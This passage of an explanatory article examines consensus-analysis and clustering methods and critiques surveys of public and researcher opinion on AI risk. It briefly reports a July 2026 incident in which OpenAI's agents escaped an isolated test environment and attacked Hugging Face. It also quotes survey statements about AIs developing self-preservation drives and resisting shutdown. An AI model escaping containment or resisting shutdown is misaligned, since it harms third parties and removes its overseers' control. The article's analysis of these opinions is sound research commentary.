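Even so, they didn't agree on every question. Nearly all said pallor and weakness were signs of excessive bleeding, but 41% said a retained placenta could cause it. Sibley and colleagues therefore checked each question separately and counted an answer as agreed only if at least 72% of people gave it.

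They then compared the three groups. Lay women and traditional attendants didn't differ significantly on any question. Skilled attendants differed from lay women on 20 questions and from traditional attendants on 15, mostly about causes and treatments. These are the shares who answered yes to four of them:

| Question | Skilled attendants | Traditional attendants | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do malevolent spirits cause excessive bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% |
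| Does a retained placenta cause it? | 100% | 30% | 45% |
| Are women who have had many children at greater risk? | 100% | 32% | 14% |
| Must a woman bleed after birth to cleanse the womb? | 29% | 95% | 92% |

Twenty questions are only 9% of the questionnaire, but a woman can die if some of them are answered wrongly. There may also have been more differences. Because the researchers made 702 comparisons, they set a very strict threshold for significance, so with 14 skilled attendants they could detect only large differences.

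The eigenvalue test would probably have missed the skilled attendants if they had stayed in the sample. Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, if 14 of 149 people reversed a tenth of the answers, the ratio would still be about 30 to 1. Sibley and colleagues found the differences because they knew each person's role and compared the roles directly. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) investigated how many models of bleeding that women and their carers held in Matlab, and found two, one associated with traditional attendants and the other with skilled attendants.

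People's answers may also differ from what they do. Most people in the survey believed that spirits cause heavy bleeding, but the accounts given by 18 women who had bled heavily and their carers included only one mention of spirits as a cause. Researchers should be equally careful about inferring how lab staff behave at work from a shared belief about catastrophe.

### Separate analyses

When researchers know which groups might differ, they can analyse each one separately. In Matlab, pairs of skilled attendants gave the same answer 78% of the time, compared with 69% for pairs of traditional attendants and 67% for unrelated pairs. A match rate of 78% corresponds to a competence of about 0.75, which is high enough to derive a separate, usable answer key from 14 people.

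Two groups can each pass the test without sharing an answer key. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* (Ng and Cauchi, 2026) analysed 399 adults' lists of their favourite foods, traditional foods and the foods they ate most often. The whole sample passed easily, with ratios between 6.8 and 8.1 and no negative competences. The urban and rural respondents also passed separately, but their lists differed. Rural people often named imported rice as a traditional food, and sausages were fairly prominent among urban favourites but absent from rural ones. For favourite foods, the ratio was higher for the whole sample than for either group alone, so combining different groups doesn't necessarily lower it.

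Lists can also make people appear to agree when they don't. Suppose people name six foods at random from a menu of sixty. Any two of them will match on about 82% of the menu, mainly because both leave out most of it. If we treat "named" and "not named" as two answers, the usual correction for guessing lowers the match rate to 0.64, which implies a competence of 0.8 for people who share no preferences. This may partly explain why mean competence in Kiribati was above 0.9. A survey that asked lab staff to tick their main worries in a long list of AI risks would have the same problem.

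Separate analyses are less useful when nobody knows who belongs to which group. Romney and colleagues thought their data on hot and cold remedies might contain two cultures, so they analysed the 12 people with positive loadings separately. The first two factors were again almost equal, so a hidden second culture did not explain this pattern in the full sample.

### Residual agreement

If researchers don't know the groups, they can look at the agreement that the one-key model doesn't explain. For each pair of respondents, they subtract the product of the two estimated competences from the corrected match rate. If the model fits, the remaining differences are small and random.

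In the example of two equal camps, the model predicts a corrected match rate of 0.48 for every pair. The actual rate is 0.16 higher for pairs in the same camp and 0.16 lower for pairs in different camps, so the division that the eigenvalue test missed is easy to see. The evidence is stronger with the 80/20 split. Two people with zero competence should match on half of the questions, but two members of camp B match on 82%, which is far more than guessing would produce.

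A researcher can also examine the loadings on the second factor, which sort people by these residuals. Gatewood and Cameron point out in *Examining the Second Consensus Factor* that respondents commonly agree on some questions and vary considerably on others. The second factor can help show whether that variation follows subgroup lines. Mathews and Drake describe how the anthropologist Dengah used residual agreement this way in a study of two Pentecostal sects in Brazil. The sects largely agreed on the core elements of a complete life but differed on the importance of other elements.

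Ng and Cauchi summarised the residuals in a single average, the root-mean-square residual, and found a poorer fit among rural respondents for two of the three lists. Such an average can hide a small group. In the 80/20 example, pairs from camp B make up only 4% of all pairs, and the average residual is 0.13 even though the residual for those pairs is 0.64.

### Models with several answer keys

*Cultural consensus theory for multiple consensus truths* (Anders and Batchelder, 2012) drops the assumption that everyone shares one answer key. Its model assigns each person to one of several groups, each with its own key. It estimates the groups, the keys and people's competences together, so the researcher does not need to know beforehand who belongs to which group.

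The assignment uses the questions on which the keys differ. Suppose that keys A and B differ on ten questions, and that a person with a competence of 0.8 gives A's answer to eight of them and B's to two. Someone with that competence gives their own group's answer 90% of the time, so each answer favours one key by 9 to 1. Two of the answers for A cancel the two for B, and the remaining six favour A by 9⁶ to 1, which is more than half a million to 1.

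Estimating several keys from the same data is harder than estimating one. Each key needs enough respondents, so the rule of thumb of about thirty people applies to each group, not to the whole sample. The researcher also has to decide how many keys to allow, usually by fitting the model with one, two or more and comparing the results. Some people may not fit any single group. For example, a safety researcher who moved from a university to an AI company might draw on the beliefs of both.

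Bayesian versions of the model allow a better check than a fixed ratio. The researcher fits a model with one answer key, uses it to simulate hundreds of sets of answers, and calculates the eigenvalues of each set. If the real second eigenvalue is larger than almost all of the simulated second eigenvalues, one key isn't enough. In the example of two equal camps, with 200 questions, chance would produce a second eigenvalue of no more than about 2. The actual value is 16, so the sample would fail this check even though the ratio of its first eigenvalue to its second reaches 3 to 1. A sample can also fail for other reasons, such as questions of unequal difficulty, so the researcher still has to look at how the people divide.

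This check is different from a test of convergence, which Bayesian studies routinely report. Oravecz and colleagues, for example, ran their estimation for the survey on feeling loved in eight parallel chains and confirmed that the chains converged. Convergence means that the calculation has settled on stable results, which can happen even when a one-key model is fitted to a sample with two camps.

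Some users of Bayesian models now want a ratio of around 5 to 1. This is better than 3 to 1, but a sample could still pass if it contained two equal camps that differed on a sixth of the questions, or if one in six respondents had a completely unrelated answer key.

### Does the method presuppose what it finds?

The anthropologist Robert Aunger argued that no threshold would solve the problem. In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (1999), he objected to describing a people by one ideal set of beliefs when its members disagree. He used consensus analysis as his test case because he considered it the best available method for producing such descriptions.

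Aunger interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. He ran the analysis repeatedly on different parts of the data, for instance without the youngest people or with other sets of questions. The beliefs identified as shared changed significantly each time. Random samples from a single ethnic group produced answer keys that varied almost as much as those from different groups. A person's competence also depended on whom he grouped them with, and he found no criterion within the method for choosing the right group. He concluded that researchers must already know that a system of beliefs is shared before they analyse it.

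His other argument drew on published studies of beliefs about hot and cold foods. These beliefs go back to Hippocrates and have spread from person to person, but they often fail the test. Americans, who have no such tradition, agreed with each other about which foods were hot or cold as much as people in a group that did have one, apparently because they applied what they knew about spices and the temperature of cooked dishes. Whether people agree on a belief is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they learned it from each other.

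Romney's reply in the same issue, *Culture Consensus as a Statistical Model* (1999), defended the method as a statistical model for estimating shared knowledge. On this view, the single answer key is a hypothesis that data can contradict. Romney and colleagues had taken the same position in 1986, when they wrote that not all data would conform to the assumptions.

Romney has the stronger argument about circularity, because a method that presupposed its conclusion could not have rejected the hot and cold data. Aunger's reanalyses are also weaker evidence than they seem, since small samples vary by chance and any statistic changes when the researcher removes people or questions. Aunger admitted breaking some unwritten rules of the method, for example by recoding answers as missing.

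But Aunger was right that in practice researchers need outside knowledge of which groups might differ, such as the roles of the birth attendants in Matlab. The eigenvalue test can reject a single answer key, but it is too weak to confirm one, as the two camps show. Aunger's point about learning also applies to AI. If lab staff agree about a risk, consensus analysis can't determine whether they adopted the view from colleagues or reached it separately from similar experience.

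Aunger proposed that researchers describe a group by the distribution of its members' beliefs instead of by a single value. A researcher can do this and also fit a consensus model. Publishing both would let readers see which entries in the answer key were decided by a narrow vote.

### How recruitment can create agreement

Even a perfect test covers only the people in the sample. Aunger observed that people's social networks usually consist of those who think like them. Researchers who can't get a staff directory often use snowball sampling, in which each respondent suggests others, so the sample tends to stay within such a network.

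Suppose half of lab staff belong to camp A and half to camp B, and their answer keys are unrelated. A random sample would have an eigenvalue ratio of about 1 to 1 and fail the test. Now suppose a researcher starts with one person from camp A, each participant suggests two colleagues, and nine out of ten suggestions are from the participant's own camp. The first two recruits will be 90% camp A on average, the next four 82%, the next eight 76% and the next sixteen 70%. The researcher then has 31 people, about as many as the rule of thumb requires. Roughly 23 of them are from camp A, and the ratio is just over 3 to 1, enough to pass the test. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the industry shares one culture, and the eight people from camp B would seem to know little about it.

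Members of a network may also have discussed the questions with each other, which raises agreement further, as it did for Ada and Ben.

Mathews and Drake justify selecting respondents instead of sampling at random on the usual grounds that people need some experience of a subject to know the shared beliefs about it. They surveyed 80 participants in partnerships between universities and non-profits, and deliberately included students, staff, professors and heads of non-profits. If a population has one answer key, a varied group of knowledgeable people is enough to recover it. But if there are several keys, the sample can't show how common each one is, and it will miss any key whose holders weren't invited.

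In Matlab, 57 of the 149 respondents took part because one of 20 women had named them as influential in her childbirth. Sibley and colleagues also drew lay women from a list of residents, and found no significant differences between the women recruited in these two ways. A survey of lab staff could include a similar check by starting referral chains in several companies and teams and recording who suggested whom. If people in the same chain agree much more than people in different chains, the researcher should analyse the chains separately before claiming that lab staff share a belief.

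## Which groups of opinion on AI have these methods found?

The most direct use of cultural consensus theory to study opinions about AI comes from a poll of the US public. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) dropped the homogeneity assumption, fitted a model that infers the number of answer keys, and found four.

The polling company Morning Consult collected the data online from 2,105 adults between 8 and 10 September 2021. The 62 questions covered 18 possible harms of AI, 12 possible benefits, 15 uses that might be responsible or irresponsible, the quality of current regulation, trust in ten kinds of institution to set standards, and AI's part in six social problems, such as the spread of misinformation. Each question had four possible answers, scored from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive), and Gürkan and Suchow rescaled these scores to lie between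 0 and 1. A group with a score near 0 is very concerned about a harm, or thinks that a use of AI is irresponsible.

These are the four groups' answers to the most contested question in each of five blocks:

| Question | Group 1 (1,217 people) | Group 2 (504) | Group 3 (218) | Group 4 (166) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about less personal interaction | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of smarter technology | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
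| Automation of manufacturing jobs | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Trust in colleges and universities | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| AI's part in threats to democracy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The groups disagreed most about the automation of manufacturing jobs. They agreed more about the opacity of AI. Groups 1, 2 and 3, which contain 92% of the sample, were all strongly concerned about a lack of transparency in how AI systems make decisions. According to Gürkan and Suchow, people in group 2 worried about the harms of AI but believed it was well regulated and trusted the institutions that oversee it.

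Group membership had little to do with age, gender or where people lived. People who worked in government, earned more than $100,000 or were not Christian tended to be slightly more negative about AI.

### How the model chooses the number of groups

Gürkan and Suchow used a Dirichlet process instead of comparing models with different numbers of answer keys. The process assigns a probability to every possible way of dividing a population into groups and sets no maximum number of groups.

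One way to picture it is as a stick that represents the whole population. The first group gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on forever. If the first four fractions are 60%, 50%, 70% and 50%, the first four groups get 60%, 20%, 14% and 3% of the population, which leaves 3% for all the others.

A parameter called α controls the size of the fractions, which average 1/(1 + α). With an α of 1, each break takes half of the remaining stick on average, and with an α of 4 it takes a fifth. A higher α therefore leads to more and smaller groups.

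The stick describes only the model's assumptions about group sizes before it has any data. Each group has its own probabilities for each answer, and the model assigns people by multiplying each group's share by how likely their answers are in that group. Suppose two groups have shares of 60% and 20%, and someone's answers are ten times as likely in the second group. The weights are 0.6 × 1 and 0.2 × 10, so the person belongs to the second group with a probability of 77%. Someone whose answers fit neither group can be placed in a new one, which takes its share from the unused part of the stick.

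This procedure is more flexible than fixing the number of groups, but it still favors some numbers over others. If people join one at a time, the nth person starts a new group with probability α/(α + n − 1) before the model uses any answers. With an α of 1, the expected number of groups among n people is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, or about 5 for 100 people and about 8 for 2,105. The answers can lead to a different number, as they may have done here, but Gürkan and Suchow don't report how their result changes with α.

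The group sizes also look more certain than they are. The estimation procedure draws many possible assignments, and Gürkan and Suchow put each person in their most frequent group from the last 100 draws. Someone who appeared in group 1 in 51 draws and in group 2 in 49 counts as a full member of group 1. Gürkan and Suchow also report that group 1 holds about 55.3% of the sample, but 1,217 out of 2,105 is 57.8%. The four group counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably wrong.

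### Strong opinions or habits of answering?

Groups 3 and 4 make up 18% of the sample. On the five questions in the table, group 3's values are all 0.04 or lower and group 4's are all 0.89 or higher. These people may be convinced opponents and enthusiasts, but someone rushing through 62 ratings, or someone who always chooses one end of a scale, would give similar answers.

The rescaling makes such people stand out more. The model works with log-odds, which stretch the ends of a scale away from the middle. If the four answers become 0.02, 0.34, 0.66 and 0.98, for example, the step from the lowest answer to the next is about 2.4 times as large as the step between the two middle answers. People who use the ends of the scale will look very different from everyone else, even if their views are only slightly stronger.

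Consensus models of this type can estimate how far each person pushes their answers towards the extremes. But if a few hundred people share this habit, a separate answer key can explain their answers just as well. Gürkan and Suchow report no check that would distinguish the two explanations.

One value in the table also suggests a possible coding problem. On the stated scale, group 1's 0.11 means that most of the sample thought AI was unlikely to bring smarter technology, which would be a strange view for most Americans to hold. The value would make sense if the numbers instead followed the order of the options on the screen, with "very likely" first. Group 3 would then be people who chose the first option nearly every time, and group 4 people who chose the last. The paper doesn't give the order of the options, so this is only a possibility, but anyone with the raw data could check it quickly.

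Another survey from 2021 included a check for careless answers. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, asked 3,524 US adults about AI that spring. Because other researchers had found people paying less attention to online surveys during the pandemic, they repeated their analysis without the inattentive respondents. If Gürkan and Suchow did the same and groups 3 and 4 mostly disappeared, they would have two groups instead of four.

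The result on manufacturing jobs would probably hold without the two extreme groups, 3 and 4. They account for about 72% of the variance that made the question the most contested, but groups 1 and 2 also differ by 0.57 on it, more than on any other question in the table. Groups 1 and 2 differ by only 0.17 on threats to democracy, so most of the apparent conflict over that question comes from groups 3 and 4.

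The poll took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when few Americans had knowingly talked to a capable AI system. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) finds that US adults see both risks and benefits in AI, much as they did in its 2022 report. That suggests some stability in the overall mix of opinion, but the sizes of the four groups could have changed a lot.

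### Classes of risk and benefit

Latent class analysis is a more common way of sorting survey respondents. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of a fixed number of classes, and that members of a class have the same probability of giving each answer. It also assumes that, within a class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another, so any relationship between answers must come from differences between the classes.

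Gürkan and Suchow object that latent class analysis identifies subgroups but can't infer what their members believe in common. This seems too harsh, because a class's answer probabilities are similar to an answer key. However, the method lacks a measure of competence, since it treats all members of a class as interchangeable.

In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) applied latent class analysis to a representative survey of 2,700 US adults from February and March 2020 and found five classes. The negative class saw more risk than benefit, the ambivalent class saw a lot of both, and the tepid class saw slightly more benefit than risk. The ambiguous class saw moderate levels of both, and the indifferent class saw low levels of both.

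Bao (2022) then used the method on AI researchers in a dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. Bao surveyed 2,352 US-based researchers who had published papers on AI and analysed responses from the 2,199 who described their work as related to AI and came from a scientific field. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten consequences, on a scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". After a preliminary analysis, Bao kept eight. The four benefits were a stronger economy, better national security, better health and help against terrorism. The four risks were more inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and the loss of jobs.

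Bao merged the seven possible answers into three levels: unlikely, somewhat likely, and likely or more. This removes much of the problem with extreme answers, since "likely" and "certain" count as the same level. But it doesn't help with people who give the same answer to every question. Someone who calls all eight consequences likely ends up in the ambivalent class, someone who calls them all unlikely ends up in the indifferent class, and someone who always picks the middle level looks ambiguous.

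Other answers from the ambivalent researchers, the largest class, make it unlikely that they were simply agreeing with everything. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 4.43 with "There will be unintended consequences of AI applications" but only 2.19 with the claim that existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient. People who agree with everything would have scored high on both.

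*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a second analysis by the same research group. Bao, Calice and Brossard published this analysis in 2025, apparently using the same 2,352 researchers.

 It used latent profile analysis, a relative of latent class analysis that works with numerical scores instead of categories and usually assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The two methods gave quite different results:

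| Class | Researchers, latent class | Researchers, latent profile | Public, latent class | Public, latent profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk, high benefit) | 41% | 40.9% | 29% | 21.2% |
| Supportive (low risk, high benefit) | 23% | 20.6% | None | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (high risk, low benefit) | 21% | 9.5% | 33% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous (medium risk and benefit) | 9% | 28.8% | 8% | 45.9% |
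| Indifferent (low risk, low benefit) | 6% | 0.2% | 7% | 3.1% |
| Tepid (slightly more benefit than risk) | None | None | 24% | None |

The ambivalent and supportive shares of researchers hardly changed, but the sceptical share fell by more than half, the ambiguous share tripled, and the indifferent class almost disappeared. If the respondents were the same, these changes came from the analysis rather than from a shift in opinion. A journalist could cite the same survey to report that one in five AI researchers is sceptical or that one in ten is.

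In both analyses, researchers are more often supportive than the public, and the largest group of researchers expects AI to do both a lot of good and a lot of harm.

The dissertation also helps explain why Gürkan and Suchow found such a weak link with demographics. Age and gender explained only 0.6% of the variation in researchers' perception of risk and 1.9% of the variation in perceived benefit. Values, such as political ideology and deference to scientific authority, explained a further 4.6% and 8.6%. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were important influences on the US public's attitudes to AI. People of the same age and gender may well belong to different groups, then, because their values differ. Even so, all the factors Bao measured left almost nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

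### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Unlike these studies, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) concentrated on catastrophic risk. It reported that experts either see AI as a tool that humans can control or expect future AI systems to be agents that have their own drives and that humans may not be able to control.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had derived from interviews with AI experts. Five of the statements formed the two views:

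| Statement | View | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Tool | 43% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | Tool | 35% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |

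Field calculated the correlations between statements and drew a network linking those with a correlation of at least 0.25. The network shows which beliefs tend to go together but, unlike latent class analysis or a consensus model, doesn't assign people to groups. The two clusters of statements therefore needn't correspond to two camps of experts. The same network could appear if most experts were near the middle and leaned slightly one way or the other. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak, because one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

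If 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can believe that a danger is exaggerated and still want the people who build AI to take it seriously.

The contrast between professions depends on very few people. Safety researchers rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so the group probably had seven respondents. Most of them had taken part in the same fellowship programme, which funded the study.

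Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry could explain their familiarity with the research. Field also found that 21% of the experts knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Other experts had at least heard of the concept, although Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had.

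### Voting on other people's statements

Researchers decided what to ask in all of these surveys, but Polis, an open-source tool for mapping opinion, lets participants write the statements. Each person votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's short statements and can add new ones, but can't reply to anyone. The software then places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into groups, choosing the number of groups that gives the clearest separation.

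In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, used Polis to ask about 1,000 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, which agreed on most of the statements but disagreed on some, such as whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

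Polis scores each statement to find those with broad support. It estimates the share of each group that agrees, using the formula (A + 1)/(N + 2), where A is the number of people in the group who agreed and N is the number who voted. It then multiplies these estimates to get the score. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting as unanimous support. If only two members of a group have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 75% instead of 100%.

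Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200, and everybody votes. A statement with 90% support in the large group and 10% in the small one has 74% support overall, but its score is about 0.09. A statement with 70% support in both groups has less support overall but scores 0.49. The score therefore favours statements that both groups accept over those that have a majority only because of the larger group's votes.

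Anthropic used the highest-scoring statements to write a set of principles and trained a model on them. The team reported in 2024 that this model was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

Because the score ignores the size of the groups, a small group can greatly lower the score of a statement that nearly everyone else supports. It therefore matters whether the groups are real. For example, the score could be applied to the four groups that Gürkan and Suchow found, for a statement that AI companies should explain how their systems make decisions. If 90% of people in each of groups 1, 2 and 3 agreed but only 10% of group 4 did, about 84% of the whole sample would support the statement, but its score would be 0.07. A statement with 55% support in every group would score higher,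 at 0.09. If group 4 turned out to be people who had ticked the same column throughout, leaving it out would raise the first statement's score to 0.73.

### Are the groups real?

These studies found different groups of opinion, which isn't surprising because they asked different people different questions. But the two analyses by Bao's research group suggest that the number and size of the groups depend heavily on the method, even when the questions are similar. This may be because opinions about AI vary continuously and the models divide them into groups.

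A latent class model will sort people into classes whether or not those classes exist, and sometimes no amount of data could show whether they do. Suppose people's attitudes to AI are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and each person answers yes to each of three questions with a probability equal to their position. A quarter of them will say yes to all three, a quarter will say no to all three, and each of the six mixed patterns will come from a twelfth of them. Now suppose there are two equal camps instead. Members of one camp say yes to each question with a probability of 21.1%, and members of the other with a probability of 78.9%. Every pattern of answers is as common as before, so even a million people's answers wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two populations.

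Imitating the line takes more classes as the number of questions grows, and eight yes/no questions require five. Bao also used eight questions and found five classes, but the questions had three answer levels and covered both risk and benefit, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly.

The usual way of choosing the number of classes doesn't solve this problem. Bao chose five partly because that model had the lowest Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with complexity. With 2,199 respondents, a sixth class has to raise the log-likelihood by about 65 points to lower this score. In a sample four times as large, the same average improvement per respondent would gain four times as many points, but the threshold would rise only to about 77. If opinions vary continuously, larger surveys will therefore tend to find more classes.

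The four groups in Gürkan and Suchow's table look like sections of a continuum from hostility to enthusiasm, because they seem to differ only in how positive they are. Group 4 is the most positive on all five questions, followed by groups 2, 1 and 3. The main evidence against a continuum is the description of group 2 as worried about harms but trusting of institutions.

Bao's classes differ along at least two dimensions, because the ambivalent and sceptical researchers see similar risks but expect very different benefits. Across all the researchers, perceptions of risk and benefit were almost unrelated, with a standardised coefficient of −0.04. But splitting each of two unrelated scales into high and low automatically produces four types of people: supportive, sceptical, ambivalent and indifferent. The evidence that researchers judge risk and benefit separately is therefore much stronger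 than the evidence that they form five groups.

Testing whether classes also differ in other opinions gives some reassurance. Bao's sceptical researchers were much more worried than the supportive ones that AI would worsen discrimination by income or social class (3.98 compared with 2.41 out of 5). Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, tested a more distant topic: whether classes based on nine questions about AI risk also differ in their concern about road safety. Such differences show that the classes are informative, but they would add nothing if a person's scores for risk and benefit predicted the same opinions equally well, which they might.

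A fairer test would fit both kinds of model to the same answers and compare how well they predict the answers of people left out of the analysis. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a model that treats attitudes as continuous, but didn't compare it with one that sorts people into classes. Researchers could also publish the distribution of people's scores. If there are two clearly separate camps, the distribution should have two peaks with few people in between.

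## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and whom do they represent?

Bao's five classes describe only the researchers who answered an e-mailed survey, about one in twelve of those who received it. Most claims about what "AI researchers" think come from similar surveys. Surveyors write to a list of people who have published on AI, and a tenth or fewer reply. The list leaves some researchers out, and those who reply may think differently from those who don't.

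### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

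The most quoted question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. AI Impacts also put two other versions of the question to respondents. The three versions together drew 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%, distributed as follows:

| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Share of answers |
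|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% |
| From 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 26% |

The mean is well above the median because of the people in the last row. For the overall mean to be 18.2%, their answers must average between 27% and 60%. Half of the researchers gave answers below 10%.

All of these figures cover other outcomes as well as extinction. Someone who is certain that humanity will survive, but sees a 15% chance that it permanently loses control of its future, should answer 15%.

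Other answers in the same survey suggest less support for slowing AI down. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, as Portfolio reports. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, although their estimate shifted by decades when the question was worded differently.

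In earlier rounds, the median probability given to the worst outcome was 5%. The first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", so its 5% isn't directly comparable with the latest result. The 2023 round used the same general question as the latest one, and its 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

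The median therefore doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. This can happen because people prefer round numbers. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 round, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that about 40% of respondents had given a probability of 10%. If he meant 10% or more, and hardly anyone answers 7% or 8%, the median would move from 5% to 10% if that share rose from 40% to 51%. It would be misleading to describe that change as researchers now thinking catastrophe is twice as likely.

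The survey represents, at best, people who published at six venues in 2023. AI Impacts itself thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less and less at such venues. The answers also predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That incident intensified the debate about risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

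### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They drew up a list of 165,226 people who had posted papers since 2020 in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website for research papers. Besides specialists in AI, the list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They invited 99,516 people chosen at random from the list and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of these came from people at universities or research organisations.

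Of the respondents, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), and only 3% named existential risk.

The 3% figure depends on how finely the categories are divided. O'Donovan and colleagues counted several related worries separately from existential risk (3.4%): alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories come to as much as 12%, which would put them ahead of malicious use. The real total is probably lower, because one reply could count in up to three categories, and some of these people may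 not have had a catastrophe in mind. Still, 3% is not a good estimate of how many researchers worry most about losing control of AI.

Even the 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have had similar priorities. Portfolio reports that 83% of them found the easier spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning over the next thirty years, the highest share for any concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came second at 77%, while powerful AI with badly set goals was at 46%. If UCL had asked these people its open question, they too might well have named misinformation more often than extinction.

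O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI.

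| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Authors at six leading venues | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 10% |
| UCL | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| AAAI | Members of a scientific society | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely |

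The AAAI result is not by itself a reason to stop worrying about extinction, though people sometimes cite it as one. AI Impacts asked about all future advances in AI, including methods nobody has invented yet. A researcher who expects today's methods to fail may still think better ones will arrive soon, and some researchers in an October 2026 survey held both views.

### The survey reported in November 2026

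Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The survey is almost certainly a poll by the publication Cybernews, which had the same result and also emphasised self-improving AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. The poll therefore used a new sample rather than reanalysing the answers AI Impacts had collected almost two years earlier.

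Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow frontier development, 15.7% wanted to halt it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages are consistent with 102 answers, 40 for slowing down and 16 for a halt, so "more than half" means 56 people. Even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

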